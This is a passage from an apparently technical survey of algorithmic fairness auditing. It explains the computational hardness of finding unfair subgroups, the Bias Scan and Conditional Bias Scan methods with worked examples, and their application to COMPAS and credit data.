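At each subgroup size, their algorithm runs a learner twice on a sample of people, once to predict the classifier's decisions and once to predict the reverse of those decisions. The first run leads to subgroups the classifier favours, and the second to subgroups it disfavours. A good enough learner is hard to find. According to Hsu and colleagues, no known learner for general halfspaces gets its error below a constant, even when the attributes are normally distributed.

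A suitable learner exists for halfspaces through the origin, the point that represents a person with average attributes. It first fits a polynomial to the decisions and uses the polynomial's derivatives to identify a small number of relevant directions. It then tries a collection of halfspaces along those directions and keeps the best. On Gaussian data, every halfspace through the origin contains exactly half of the population, so the auditor has only one subgroup size to try.

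The result is a polynomial-time approximation scheme. For any fixed error $\varepsilon$, the auditor finds in polynomial time a subgroup whose gap is within about $\varepsilon$ of the largest. The exponent of that polynomial rises steeply as $\varepsilon$ falls. In the earlier version of the paper, the sample alone has size $d^{O(1/\varepsilon^4)}$ for $d$ attributes. For an error of 10 percentage points, $1/\varepsilon^4$ is 10,000, so the result is theoretical and the algorithm cannot be run in practice.

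It also doesn't cover minorities, since a subgroup with a tenth of the population is not a halfspace through the origin. The Gaussian assumption also excludes categorical attributes such as sex and race, which are the usual subject of an audit. Even the more general reduction requires continuous attributes, because its proof slides a halfspace's threshold until the subgroup reaches a prescribed size. With sex coded as 0 or 1, sliding the threshold can select only nobody, one sex or everybody. Hsu and colleagues point to a test by Rubinfeld and Vasilyan that checks whether data are close enough to Gaussian for the guarantee to hold. It compares averages of powers of the attributes with their Gaussian values. A balanced yes/no attribute coded as −1 and 1 has an average fourth power of 1, compared with 3 for a standard Gaussian attribute.

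### General halfspaces stay hard

If the halfspace may lie anywhere, the search is hard even on Gaussian data. Hsu and colleagues prove this by assuming that Learning With Errors (LWE), a problem underlying much of modern cryptography, is hard. In LWE, the solver sees many random vectors, each paired with a number, and must tell whether the numbers are random or computed from the vectors. Each computed number is found by taking a weighted sum of the vector's entries with secret weights, adding a little noise, and keeping only the remainder after division by a fixed number.

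The proof turns this puzzle into a classifier. Line people up by a secret weighted sum of their attributes and cut the line into narrow stripes. The classifier accepts nearly everyone in the lower half of each stripe and rejects nearly everyone in the upper half. Now pick a stripe that starts at the average person and compare two halfspaces:

- everyone above a point one sixth of the way into the stripe;
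- everyone below a point one third of the way into it.

Everyone in the population is in at least one of the two halfspaces, and only the people between the two points are in both. A group's signed weighted gap is the sum of its members' contributions, and the whole population's gap is zero. The two halfspaces' gaps therefore add up to the gap of the people in between, nearly all of whom the classifier accepts. At least one of the halfspaces must have at least half of that gap.

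An auditor who doesn't know the secret weights sees decisions that look like coin flips, which would be fair to every halfspace. Distinguishing these decisions from real coin flips would solve LWE. So no polynomial-time auditor can guarantee finding a subgroup with even a small fraction of the largest weighted gap, where "small" can mean one over any fixed power of the number of attributes. Nor can it reliably report whether an unfair subgroup exists. However, the hidden gap shrinks as attributes are added, so the proof doesn't rule out a fast auditor that ignores every weighted gap below a fixed level such as 0.05.

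The LWE assumption has held so far in 2026, despite new attacks. *A Provable Subexponential-Time Algorithm for LWE from n+o(n) Samples* (Hu, 2026) gives an algorithm that takes $2^{\Theta(n/\ln\ln n)}$ steps. That is slower than the $2^{n^{\alpha}}$ steps, with $\alpha$ below 1, that would contradict the assumption, and Hu's combinations of noise and divisor differ from those Hsu and colleagues use. In November, Anthropic released a faster method for Module-LWE, a structured variant of LWE, but it requires a large quantum computer, according to *What is lattice-based cryptography?* (Naru News, 2026).

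### Hardness as a selling point

In *Searching for Unfairness in Algorithms' Outputs* (AAAI 2025), Davidson and Ravi count the intractability of their search as an advantage. Their test applies to any algorithm that sorts people into categories. It looks for the smallest combination of protected attributes that is rare in one category and common in all the others. For instance, low-income women might make up at most 10% of one category and at least 20% of every other. Davidson and Ravi run the search as an integer program.

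They prove that the problem is NP-hard for subgroups defined by attributes joined with "or", such as "female or elderly", and conjecture the same for conjunctions, which join attributes with "and". With two categories, the conjecture follows from their theorem. Everyone outside "female or elderly" is "not female and not elderly", which is a conjunction, so reversing the coding of every attribute and swapping the categories turns one problem into the other.

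Davidson and Ravi argue that developers can't easily evade such a test, even if they know why their output is unfair. This argument is weaker than it sounds because NP-hardness concerns the worst possible input. With an ordinary input, a developer can run the same integer program as the auditor and fix whatever it finds. Random assignment would also pass the test without any search, apart from chance imbalances.

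Their experiment is a better argument for searching widely. They audited a system that flags unusual faces among 50,000 celebrity photographs with 40 annotated attributes. They compared the standard version with one trained to be fair on each attribute separately. The fair version treated 48% of two-attribute combinations unfairly, compared with 39% for the standard version, and 64% of three-attribute combinations, compared with 49%. Balancing a short list of known groups can evidently increase the share of combinations that are treated unfairly.

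The search over three-attribute combinations took sixteen hours. The paper reports 59,280 combinations, which is the total for 40 attributes if each ordering of the same three is counted separately. Ignoring order leaves 9,880. Checking each of those against 50,000 photographs takes about 500 million look-ups, which an ordinary computer can do in seconds.

### When enumeration is enough

None of these hardness results matters if the auditor has few attributes or limits the number of conditions in a rule. With $d$ yes/no attributes and at most $k$ conditions, the number of conjunctions is

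$$\sum_{j=0}^{k}\binom{d}{j}\,2^j$$

For a fixed $k$, the number of conjunctions with at most $k$ conditions grows only as the $k$-th power of $d$. Forty attributes and up to three conditions give 82,241 conjunctions. A computer that checks a million conjunctions per second would get through these in under a tenth of a second, compared with 385,000 years for all conjunctions over the 40 attributes.

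A search limited to three conditions can miss disparities that appear only in subgroups defined by more. Suppose four independent attributes each split the population in half, and a classifier accepts exactly the people who have an even number of them. Every subgroup with up to three conditions has an acceptance rate of 50%, so the search finds nothing. But every subgroup that fixes all four attributes has an acceptance rate of either 0% or 100%, and a weighted gap of 0.031.

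## Zhang and Neill's subset scan for miscalibrated subgroups

Zhang and Neill's Bias Scan searches for a subgroup by choosing the values of one attribute at a time while holding the other attributes fixed. An auditor can use it when there are too many subgroups to try them all, without limiting the number of conditions. It always finds the best set of values for the attribute it is working on, but it can miss the best combination across attributes. Unlike the audits so far, it examines a classifier's probabilities rather than its decisions, so it tests for a different failure.

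### What Bias Scan looks for

A classifier is calibrated if its predicted probabilities match how often the outcome occurs. For example, about 30% of the people it gives a 30% chance of default should default. A classifier can be calibrated overall and still be wrong about subgroups. If there are equal numbers of older and younger borrowers, and it predicts 30% for everyone when 20% of the older and 40% of the younger borrowers default, the two errors cancel in the average.

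Bias Scan searches for the subgroup whose outcomes differ most significantly from the classifier's predictions for that subgroup. Zhang and Neill call such a difference predictive bias and distinguish it from predictive fairness, which compares groups with each other.

The method compares true odds with predicted odds, where odds are the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. A probability of 80%, for example, corresponds to odds of 4. The null hypothesis is that the predicted odds are right for everyone. The alternative is that the true odds are $q$ times the predicted odds for every member of one subgroup, with the same $q$ throughout, and that the predictions for everyone else are right. The classifier underestimates the subgroup's odds if $q$ is above 1 and overestimates them if $q$ is below 1.

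If the prediction is $p$, multiplying its odds by $q$ gives a probability of

$$\frac{qp}{1-p+qp}$$

With $q = 2$, a prediction of 50% becomes 67% and a prediction of 90% becomes 95%. The result stays below 100% because $q$ multiplies the odds rather than the probability.

### The likelihood-ratio score

Bias Scan scores a subgroup by how much more probable its outcomes are under the alternative hypothesis than under the null. For a person with a positive outcome, the probability is $p$ under the null and $qp/(1-p+qp)$ under the alternative, so the ratio is $q/(1-p+qp)$. For a person with a negative outcome, the ratio is $1/(1-p+qp)$.

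If outcomes are independent, the ratio for a whole subgroup is the product of its members' ratios. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum. With $y_i = 1$ for a positive outcome and 0 for a negative one, the score of subgroup $S$ is

$$F(S)=\max_q \sum_{i\in S}\bigl[\,y_i\log q-\log(1-p_i+q\,p_i)\,\bigr]$$

For any fixed $q$, this score is additive, with one term per person. An auditor who knew the best $q$ could therefore judge each block of people separately, keeping those whose terms sum to more than zero. But the best $q$ depends on who is in the subgroup, so adding one block changes the terms of all the others.

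The score increases with the subgroup's size and the size of the error. When every prediction is 50% and the gap between outcomes and predictions is small, the score is roughly twice the number of people times the square of the gap. This approximation ranks subgroups in the same order as SubROC's measure with $\alpha$ at 0.5, halfway between the gap and the weighted gap. Among 100,000 applicants with predictions of 50%, the earlier subgroup with 1% of the population and a gap of 50 points scores 693. The one with 30% of the population and a gap of 5 points scores 150, although its weighted gap is larger.

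### Scanning one attribute

Suppose an attribute has four values, $a$, $b$, $c$ and $d$, with 100 people each, and the classifier predicts 50% for everyone. The auditor is looking for people whom the classifier underestimates, so $q$ must be at least 1.

| Value | Positive outcomes | Score on its own | Values of $q$ at which it helps |
|---|---|---|---|
| $a$ | 70 | 8.23 | 1 to 6.06 |
| $b$ | 60 | 2.01 | 1 to 2.28 |
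| $c$ | 50 | 0 | none |
| $d$ | 40 | 0 | none |

Including a value raises the score at a given $q$ if the terms for its 100 people add up to more than zero. For $b$, the total rises from zero at $q = 1$ to a peak at $q = 1.5$, then falls, becoming negative above $q = 2.28$. This happens because $b$'s 60 positive outcomes are more than the classifier predicted, but too few to fit a very large $q$.

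The ends of these ranges divide the possible values of $q$ into intervals. Inside an interval the same values help throughout, so a single subset is best for every $q$ in it. Between 1 and 2.28 that subset is $\{a, b\}$, and between 2.28 and 6.06 it is $\{a\}$. Above 6.06 nothing helps. The auditor has only two subsets to score, each at its own best $q$:

- $\{a, b\}$ scores 9.14 at $q = 1.86$;
- $\{a\}$ scores 8.23 at $q = 2.33$.

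So $\{a, b\}$ has the highest score. Adding $c$ would lower the score to 6.04, because $c$ contains 100 people whose predictions are exactly right.

At $q = 1.86$, $a$ contributes 7.67 and $b$ contributes 1.47. Each contributes less than it scores alone, because both must share one $q$. *Penalized Fast Subset Scanning* (Speakman, Somanchi et al., 2016) defends this restriction. If every value had its own $q$, any value with slightly more positive outcomes than predicted would raise the score, and the scan would pick up noise.

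The reduction in subsets to check grows quickly with the number of values. Each of $n$ values has a range with at most two ends, so there are at most $2n$ ends and $2n - 1$ intervals, compared with $2^n - 1$ non-empty subsets. For four values, Boxer, McFowland and Neill (2023) give 7 subsets instead of 15 in *Auditing Predictive Models for Intersectional Biases*. For 20 values, the count is 39 instead of 1,048,575. If the scan searches in only one direction and has no complexity penalty, every range starts at $q = 1$, and Speakman and colleagues prove that $n$ subsets are enough.

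This step is exact, meaning no other set of values can score higher while the limits on the other attributes stay fixed.

### Searching several attributes

With more than one attribute, Bias Scan repeats the step:

1. Start with everyone, so that every value of every attribute is allowed.
2. Pick an attribute at random and allow all its values again, while keeping the current limits on the others.
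3. Find the best set of values for that attribute and adopt it if it raises the score.
4. Go on to the other attributes, and stop when none of them can raise the score.
5. Start again from a random set of values for each attribute, and report the best subgroup from all the starts.

The technique is called coordinate ascent, and it changes one attribute at a time. The score never falls, so the search eventually ends, at a subgroup whose score no change to a single attribute can raise. Changing two attributes at once might still raise it.

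The running example shows the problem when the classifier's decisions are used as the outcomes and the prediction is 0.5 for everyone. Every race and sex has an acceptance rate of 50%, so none of them scores above zero. The first start therefore finds nothing, like the regression auditor.

A restart can find a higher-scoring subgroup. Suppose it begins with black people of both sexes. The classifier accepted every black man and no black woman, so the search selects black men when it optimizes over sex. With 25 people in each combination of race and sex, their score is $25 \log 2$, or about 17.3. A scan in the other direction finds black women with the same score. Of the nine possible starts, only the one that includes everyone fails, provided the search keeps its current subgroup when a step brings no gain.

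Restarts become less reliable as the pattern involves more attributes. In the earlier four-attribute example, the classifier accepts exactly the people who have an even number of the attributes. A search can find that pattern only if its starting point already fixes at least three of the four. If each attribute is equally likely to start with its first value, its second value or both, 59% of starts qualify. When the same pattern involves 20 attributes, about one start in 300 qualifies, and with 40 attributes, about one in 500,000.

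No fast version of the search could avoid every such failure unless P equals NP. With yes/no attributes, Bias Scan's subgroups are conjunctions, so Feldman and colleagues' hardness result applies too.

### A method from disease surveillance

The best evidence on how well restarts work comes from public health, where the method began. In *Fast subset scan for spatial pattern detection*, Neill (2012) wanted to detect disease outbreaks early from daily case counts. A 20% rise in fever at three local hospitals may be too small to notice at any one of them or in the city's total. The auditor's problem is much the same, with subgroups in place of hospitals.

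Earlier methods typically searched circles on a map, which suits compact outbreaks but not long or irregular ones. Neill proved that for many common scores, you can find the highest-scoring group by sorting the places by their ratio of actual to expected cases, then testing the first place, the first two, the first three and so on. That takes $N$ tests for $N$ places instead of $2^N$. When restricted to groups of nearby places, the method detected outbreaks two days sooner than existing methods.

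Sorting by that ratio doesn't work for every score. Speakman and colleagues give a counterexample with three places:

| Place | Population | Expected cases | Actual cases | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 4,000 | 300 | 1,500 | 5.0 |
| Second | 40 | 8 | 25 | 3.1 |
| Third | 40 | 4 | 12 | 3.0 |

With their score for such data, the best subset is the first and third places, although the second has a higher ratio than the third. The first place pushes $q$ close to 5, and five times the second place's expected count would be all 40 of its people, but only 25 were ill. Using intervals of $q$ avoids the mistake of ranking places by ratio, because each place is included only if it helps at that $q$.

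*Fast Multidimensional Subset Scan for Outbreak Detection and Characterization* (Neill and Kumar, 2013) extended outbreak detection to the characteristics of the people affected. Bias Scan builds most directly on *Fast subset scan for multivariate event detection* (Neill, McFowland and Zheng, 2012), whose method alternates between choosing the best set of places and choosing the best set of data streams, such as coughs, fevers and rashes.

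Neill and colleagues tested the alternating search on 647 days of emergency department records from 97 zip codes in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. They used 50 random restarts and compared the results with an exact search. In every setting they tried, the alternating search came within 2% of the best possible score at least 98% of the time. In the largest setting, the alternating search took 0.82 seconds per day of data, and the exact search took 2.7 minutes.

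These results are encouraging, but the search alternated between only places and streams. An audit with a dozen attributes alternates between twelve, which gives the search more chances to stop short of the maximum. The experiment also measured how close the score was to the maximum, but two subgroups with nearly equal scores can consist of quite different people.

### Keeping subgroups simple

The highest-scoring subgroup can be hard to describe, because each added restriction can improve the fit a little. An auditor can subtract a complexity penalty from the score. In the version Boxer and colleagues use, each attribute value included in a subgroup adds a fixed amount to the penalty, but an attribute adds nothing if all its values are included, because the description needn't mention it. Zhang and Neill also add no penalty for an attribute when only one of its values is included.

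In the worked example, a penalty of 1 per listed value makes $\{a\}$ the highest-scoring subset instead of $\{a, b\}$. The score of $\{a, b\}$ falls from 9.14 to 7.14, and that of $\{a\}$ from 8.23 to 7.23. Including the 100 people with value $b$ adds only 0.91 to the score before penalties, less than the penalty for listing $b$.

A penalty per value keeps the score additive, so the interval method still works. A value now raises the score only where its people add more than 1, which narrows its range at both ends. The range becomes 1.05 to 5.68 for $a$ and 1.12 to 2.01 for $b$. The ranges no longer start at the same point, so there are three intervals instead of two, which is why the limit is $2n - 1$. Speakman and colleagues also show that no fixed ordering of the values always works with penalties, so the simpler method of sorting and testing the top few can fail.

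No penalty is obviously right. Zhang and Neill suggest plotting the score against complexity and looking for the point beyond which more complexity raises the score only slightly.

### Bias in one place or spread out

Zhang and Neill compared Bias Scan with the lasso, a form of regression that drops terms that contribute little. They used the lasso to search the residuals, the differences between outcomes and predictions, for combinations of two, three or four attribute values. They set both methods to raise a false alarm 5% of the time on data with no bias.

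The simulated data had four attributes with six values each, so the lasso had 2,376 combinations to consider and Bias Scan had 15.8 million subgroups. The researchers added a bias of 1.5 to the log-odds of 100 people, which multiplies their odds by about 4.5. In some runs all 100 people shared one combination of values, and in others they were spread over several related combinations.

When the bias was concentrated in a single combination of two or three values, the lasso detected it more often. When the bias was spread over four, eight or sixteen combinations, Bias Scan did better, in one case detecting about 60% of the biases compared with about 25% for the lasso. Bias Scan also identified the affected people more accurately. With the bias spread over eight combinations of three values, it found 75% of the affected people on average, and 80% of those it picked out were affected. The lasso's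 figures were 35% and 45%.

The lasso has to detect each combination of attribute values separately, and each combination contains only a few affected people. Bias Scan can instead include two values for each of three attributes and treat all eight combinations as one subgroup.

The experiment favours Bias Scan because the researchers injected exactly the kind of bias its score assumes, a constant factor in the odds across a subgroup that lists of values can describe. Real errors may vary from person to person or follow a less regular boundary. The lasso's win on concentrated bias also matters, because an auditor doesn't know beforehand whether the bias is concentrated.

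### COMPAS

Zhang and Neill then applied the scan to COMPAS, a tool that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica had published data on 6,172 defendants, including whether each reoffended within two years. COMPAS gives a score from 1 to 10, not a probability, so Zhang and Neill first used logistic regression to convert each score into a predicted reoffending rate.

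The scan found two subgroups defined by prior offences. Zhang and Neill added prior offences to the prediction model, scanned again, and found two more subgroups.

| Subgroup | People | Predicted rate | Observed rate | Observed odds ÷ predicted odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *First scan* | | | | |
| More than 5 prior offences | 1,215 | 60% | 72% | 1.7 |
| No prior offences | 2,085 | 38% | 29% | 0.67 |
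| *Second scan* | | | | |
| Men under 25 | 1,101 | 50% | 60% | 1.5 |
| Women charged with misdemeanours, COMPAS score 2, 3, 6, 9 or 10 | 202 | 38% | 21% | 0.43 |

The last column is calculated from the average rates, so it only approximates the $q$ that the scan fits.

The scan didn't detect a significant bias along racial lines. This is consistent with ProPublica's finding that COMPAS was more likely to mistakenly label black defendants high-risk than white defendants, because ProPublica compared error rates, which can differ between two groups even when the predictions are calibrated for both. An auditor who ran only Bias Scan would have missed that disparity.

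The women's subgroup deserves some suspicion, because there is no obvious reason why COMPAS would overestimate the risk of women with scores of 2, 3, 6, 9 and 10 but not those with scores of 4, 5, 7 and 8. Bias Scan does not use the order of the scores, so it can pick the ones where few women happened to reoffend. COMPAS may overestimate the risk of women charged with misdemeanours in general, but by less than it did for these 202. The researchers' significance test, which repeats the scan on simulated outcomes, gives a p-value of 0.035 for the women's subgroup and below 0.005 for the young men.

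The penalty made the subgroups from the second scan much easier to explain, with a small loss of fit. Without a penalty, the subgroups had scores of 28.6 and 17.0 and involved four and five attributes. The penalty reduced the scores to 24.5 and 16.0 and the attributes to two and three. The young men's subgroup lost its conditions on race and COMPAS score, and the women's lost its conditions on race and prior offences.

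### Credit and other data

In a public credit dataset, Zhang and Neill scanned the predictions of a lasso model and found 825 people whose risk it overestimated. They were using more than 15% of their credit limit and had been late at least once in each of three ranges (30–59 days, 60–89 days, and 90 days or more). The model predicted that 90% of them would become seriously delinquent within two years, but only 79% did.

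An error of 11 points has a large effect on rankings, even though the people in this subgroup are poor risks anyway. Of the 496 people the model rated as the riskiest 1%, 470 were in this subgroup. When the researchers corrected the subgroup's odds by a constant factor, only 286 of its members remained in the top 1%. A lender who closed the accounts of the riskiest 1% would have closed 184 accounts in this subgroup that would have stayed open under the corrected odds.

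They also adapted the scan to look for subgroups with more classification errors than the model's probabilities imply. In the credit data, it found a subgroup where the average prediction and the observed rate were both 61%, but the model was overconfident, with its low predictions too low and its high predictions too high. The ordinary scan could easily overlook such a subgroup because it compares outcomes with predictions in one direction at a time.

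Zhang and Neill repeated the scan with other classifiers and with data on income, police stops, breast cancer and diabetes. For each type of classifier, the scan found significant subgroups in some of the datasets. When they held back half of the data, the subgroups showed bias in the same direction in that half, but less of it. This is normal for any search that picks the most extreme result, because the result is extreme partly by luck. The error in newly collected data is therefore likely to be smaller than the scan's estimate.

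### Running a scan

AIF360 includes a version of Bias Scan, as well as GerryFair. The auditor supplies the attributes, outcomes and predicted probabilities, and chooses whether to look for people whose probabilities the classifier overestimates or underestimates. A full audit therefore needs two runs. If the auditor supplies no predictions, the program uses the average outcome as the prediction for everyone. If the auditor also replaces the outcomes with the classifier's decisions, the scan searches for violations of statistical parity.

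The scan accepts only categorical attributes, so a demonstration notebook for Zhang and Neill's method divides continuous ones into bands. It also merges yes/no columns such as "under 25" and "25 to 45" back into a single attribute, because otherwise the scan could report a subgroup of people who are in two age bands at once. To find a second subgroup, the auditor removes the members of the first and scans the rest.

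AIF360's default settings, ten starts and a penalty of $10^{-17}$ (practically zero), are a poor choice for a thorough audit. Boxer and colleagues, who extend the method to comparisons between protected classes, used 500 starts and a penalty of 1 in their study of COMPAS. For the pattern over 20 attributes described above, ten starts would succeed about 3% of the time, and 500 starts about 81% of the time.

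## Scanning for unequal error rates between protected classes

Bias Scan compares a subgroup's outcomes only with the predictions for that subgroup. Boxer and colleagues built Conditional Bias Scan to compare people inside a protected class with people outside it. A protected class is everyone who shares one value of a protected attribute, such as women or Black defendants. The auditor chooses the class, and the method then searches inside it for the subgroup that the classifier treats worst relative to similar people outside the class, such as young Black men relative to young men of other races.

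Each method can find biases that the other misses. If a tool overestimates the risk of all young men by 10 points, whatever their race, Bias Scan can report young men, but there is no bias against young Black men relative to other young men for Conditional Bias Scan to detect. Conditional Bias Scan can report differences in error rates like those ProPublica found in COMPAS, which Bias Scan misses.

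### Choosing an event and a condition

The auditor chooses an event to compare between the classes and a condition that everyone in the comparison must meet. Each is based on the true outcome, the classifier's score or its decision. For example, if the event is being labeled high-risk and the condition is not reoffending, the scan compares false positive rates.

Let $I$ be the event, $C$ the condition, $X$ a person's other attributes, and $A$ a marker that equals 1 for members of the protected class. For a yes/no event, the classifier is unbiased if

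$$\Pr[I=1\mid C,X,A=1]=\Pr[I=1\mid C,X,A=0]$$

When the event is a score, averages take the place of probabilities. The choices lead to these metrics:

| Family | Event | Condition | What the scan compares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separation | decision | truly negative | false positive rate |
| Separation | decision | truly positive | true positive rate |
| Separation | score | truly negative, or truly positive | average score |
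| Sufficiency | outcome | positive decision | positive predictive value: the share of positive decisions that are correct |
| Sufficiency | outcome | negative decision | share of negative decisions that are wrong |
| Sufficiency | outcome | score | calibration: how often the outcome occurs at a given score |

The scan tests calibration only by checking whether the same score corresponds to the same risk inside and outside the protected class, so a score that overestimates everyone's risk equally passes.

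France's banking supervisor, ACPR (2026), describes three families of fairness criteria: separation (parity of error rates), sufficiency (parity of decision reliability) and independence (parity of outcomes, which includes statistical parity). Conditional Bias Scan covers only the first two. ACPR notes that a classifier cannot meet all these requirements at once when levels of risk differ between groups.

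For example, suppose a tool gives every defendant either a 70% or a 30% risk of reoffending and labels those at 70% high-risk. Exactly 70% of the high-risk defendants reoffend, as do exactly 30% of the others.

| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Defendants at 70% / at 30% | 50 / 50 | 80 / 20 |
| Share who reoffend | 50% | 62% |
| High-risk defendants who reoffend | 35 of 50 (70%) | 56 of 80 (70%) |
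| Non-reoffenders with a high-risk label | 15 of 50 (30%) | 24 of 38 (63%) |

A sufficiency scan finds nothing wrong, while a separation scan finds a false positive rate twice as high in group 2.

### Estimating what to expect without bias

The auditor can't observe how the classifier would treat members of the protected class if they did not belong to it. Boxer and colleagues estimate this from people outside the class, borrowing a technique from studies of medical and social interventions:

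1. Fit a model that predicts from the other attributes whether a person belongs to the protected class. The probability it gives a person is that person's propensity, $p$.
2. Give everyone outside the class a weight of $p/(1-p)$, so that people who resemble its members count for more.
3. Using only these weighted outsiders, fit a model that predicts the event from the condition and the other attributes.
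4. Apply this second model to each member of the class to get the value expected without bias.
5. Scan the class for the subgroup whose actual values differ most significantly from the expected ones.

Suppose a tool flags benefit claims as fraudulent, and an auditor wants to know whether it is biased against women. All 200 claimants in the data are honest, so every flag is a false positive.

| Age | Women | Women with a flag | Men | Men with a flag | Weight of each man |
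|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 40 | 80 | 32 (40%) | 20 | 8 (40%) | 4 |
| 40 or over | 20 | 6 (30%) | 80 | 8 (10%) | 0.25 |
| All | 100 | 38 (38%) | 100 | 16 (16%) | |

The raw gap between women and men is 22 points, but most of it arises because the women are younger and the tool flags younger people more often. With the weights, the men count as 80 younger and 20 older people, and their rate rises to 34%. The remaining 4-point gap comes entirely from older women, who have six flags instead of the two expected at the older men's rate. The scan scores older women at 3.1 and women as a whole at 0.4, so it reports older women.

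With one yes/no attribute, the auditor can read the expected rate at each age directly from the table, and the weights don't affect it. The weights matter when there are many attributes and the second model can't fit every combination, because they make it fit best for the kinds of people who are common in the protected class.

Boxer and colleagues use logistic regression for both models. For yes/no events, the scan uses the same scoring formula as Bias Scan, with the expected value in place of the classifier's prediction. When the event is a score, the scan uses a formula based on the normal distribution instead. Both formulas are additive once one parameter is fixed, so the interval method from Bias Scan still finds the best set of values for each attribute. One scan of the COMPAS data with 150 starts takes about 90 seconds.

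### Finding a bias that researchers planted

To test the method on data with a known biased subgroup, the researchers kept the attributes of the COMPAS defendants but generated new outcomes, scores and decisions, with 100 datasets for each experiment. They then added a bias to one subgroup of the protected class and left the matching subgroup outside that class unchanged. In some runs they raised the biased subgroup's predicted log-odds, and in others they lowered its true log-odds. Both changes made the tool overestimate the subgroup's risk.

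They measured accuracy by overlap, which is the number of people in both the planted and detected subgroups divided by the number in at least one of them. A perfect match scores 1, and a detected subgroup that contains the whole planted one but is twice as large scores 0.5.

All four types of scan (separation and sufficiency, each for scores and for decisions) were more accurate than GerryFair and Multiaccuracy Boost, a method that finds and corrects errors in a classifier's predictions. Separation scans did best when the bias was in the predictions, and sufficiency scans did best when it was in the outcomes. Scans of scores generally beat scans of decisions, because turning a score into a yes or no discards information.

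The comparison is clearly limited because the researchers tested their own method against competing methods they had to adapt. The planted subgroups were also lists of attribute values inside a known protected class, exactly the form Conditional Bias Scan searches for. GerryFair searches for halfspaces in the whole population and compares their error rates with the population average. The researchers added an option to make GerryFair search in one direction, let it use the protected attribute, and removed anyone outside the protected class from the subgroups it returned. They ran it for both false positive and false negative rates and reported the version that did better in most simulations.

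Multiaccuracy Boost was at a greater disadvantage. The researchers say their adapted version returns one of three sets: everyone, people with predictions above 50%, or people with predictions of 50% or less. Once people outside the protected class are removed, none of these sets is likely to match a small subgroup defined by sex and prior offences, but the first matches perfectly if the bias covers the whole class.

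When the planted bias covered the whole class, Multiaccuracy Boost was about as accurate as Conditional Bias Scan for both kinds of bias, and GerryFair was about as accurate for bias in the predictions. The experiment is therefore good evidence that Conditional Bias Scan can find small subgroups of the kind it describes, but weaker evidence of how much better it is than a method designed for the same task. Boxer and colleagues acknowledge that the competing methods' auditors were built to guide corrections to a classifier, which doesn't require such accurate detection.

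### When the scan reports a base rate

The researchers also tested data with no planted bias, raising the true and predicted log-odds of one subgroup together so that its members reoffended more often and the predictions remained correct. The separation scans still reported the subgroup, for the same reason as in the example of the two defendant groups. A difference in base rates can also hide a bias. When the researchers lowered the subgroup's base rate and planted a bias in its outcomes, the accuracy of the separation scans fell almost to zero.

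The sufficiency scan for decisions has the opposite weakness. It reported subgroups whose base rate was much lower than their counterparts', because fewer of their high-risk members go on to reoffend. Only the sufficiency scan for scores remained accurate for both kinds of bias, whatever the difference in base rates. GerryFair and Multiaccuracy Boost didn't respond to base rates either. But GerryFair was auditing false positive rates, which do change with the base rate, so it probably failed to find the subgroup.

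The sufficiency scans can also miss bias. Suppose that among borrowers with the same attributes, 30% of women and 30% of men default, but a lender's model gives every woman a risk of 40% and every man a risk of 20%. The default rate is 30% at either score, so sex doesn't help predict default once the attributes and the score are known. Sufficiency holds, and the scan finds no bias, although the women's scores are twice as high. This happens when the scores contain no information about the outcome beyond the attributes the auditor uses. In the simulations, the sufficiency scans became much less accurate at finding biased predictions as the scores contained less of this extra information. A separation scan would detect the bias in the loan example, as would Bias Scan.

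### COMPAS and German Credit

Boxer and colleagues then ran the scans on the real COMPAS data, with sex, race, age (under 25 or not), type of charge and number of prior offences as attributes. They treated a COMPAS score of 5 or more as high-risk. Among people who did not reoffend, 44% of Black men were labelled high-risk, compared with 19% of non-Black men. Without the split by sex, the figures were 42% for Black defendants and 20% for non-Black defendants. Splitting by sex therefore widens the gap from 22 to 25 points, which mostly adds detail to a known disparity. The published counts imply rates of roughly 35% for Black women and 23% for non-Black women, though rounding could shift these by a few points.

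The raw rates overstate the gap that the scan measures, because the expected rate accounts for the other attributes. If the expected rate of high-risk labels among the 1,168 Black men who did not reoffend had been 19%, their score would have been about 190. Their actual score of 100.9 implies an expected rate of at least 24%, so the adjusted gap is at most 20 points.

Like Bias Scan, the sufficiency scans found no significant bias against Black defendants. The results for other protected classes also depend strongly on the metric. In this table, "counterpart" means the matching subgroup outside the protected class.

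| Protected class | Metric | Subgroup found | Rate | Counterpart's rate | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | false positive rate | men | 44% | 19% | 100.9 |
| Under 25 | false positive rate | people on felony charges | 55% | 29% | 149.2 |
| More than 5 prior offences | false positive rate | the whole class | 66% | 26% | 125.5 |
| 25 or older | positive predictive value | men with at most 5 prior offences | 52% | 67% | 52.9 |

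COMPAS is biased against younger defendants when measured by false positive rate, but against older men when measured by predictive value. This is partly because younger defendants reoffend more often (56%, compared with 46% of older ones), which raises their false positive rate even if the predictions are right. But the sufficiency scan for scores also found the older men, so the difference in base rates doesn't fully explain the result. The result fits Zhang and Neill's earlier finding that COMPAS underestimates the risk of men under 25.

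A high score from a separation scan shows that error rates differ, but the auditor still has to find out why. People with more than five prior offences have a higher score than Black men, yet few would call it discrimination for a crime-prediction tool to treat them as risky. *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*, by Pfohl, Harris and colleagues, shows that equal performance across subgroups is also an unreliable measure of fairness when the data accurately represent populations that differ because of real-world disparities. The COMPAS data are harder still to interpret because they count a new arrest as "reoffending", and police arrest some groups more often than others for the same behaviour.

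The version published in 2026 adds a second case, a model trained on the public German Credit dataset of 1,000 borrowers. The scan found statistically significant intersectional biases in that model's predictions too.

### How much depends on the regressions

Every result depends on the expected values, which Boxer and colleagues warn are reliable only if both models are well specified, meaning that their form matches the attributes' real effects. Ordinary logistic regression has the same weakness as the linear regression in GerryFair's auditor, because it only adds up the effects of separate attributes. Suppose a tool is especially likely to label people high-risk if they are both young and facing felony charges, whatever their race. A regression fitted to non-Black defendants may underestimate how often this happens. The scan would then report a bias against young Black defendants on felony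 charges, even though the tool treats their white counterparts the same way. The simulations barely test for this error, because the researchers generated the true log-odds as a weighted sum of the attributes plus noise, which suits logistic regression.

Estimating the expected values also requires enough comparable people outside the class. With men as the protected class, the sufficiency scan for scores picked out seven Native American men aged 25 or older, one of whom reoffended. The comparison group was two women, both of whom reoffended. The men's score of 31.2 was the third highest of any class in that scan. Seven people can produce a score that large only if the model gave a typical member of the group a chance of reoffending above 99%.

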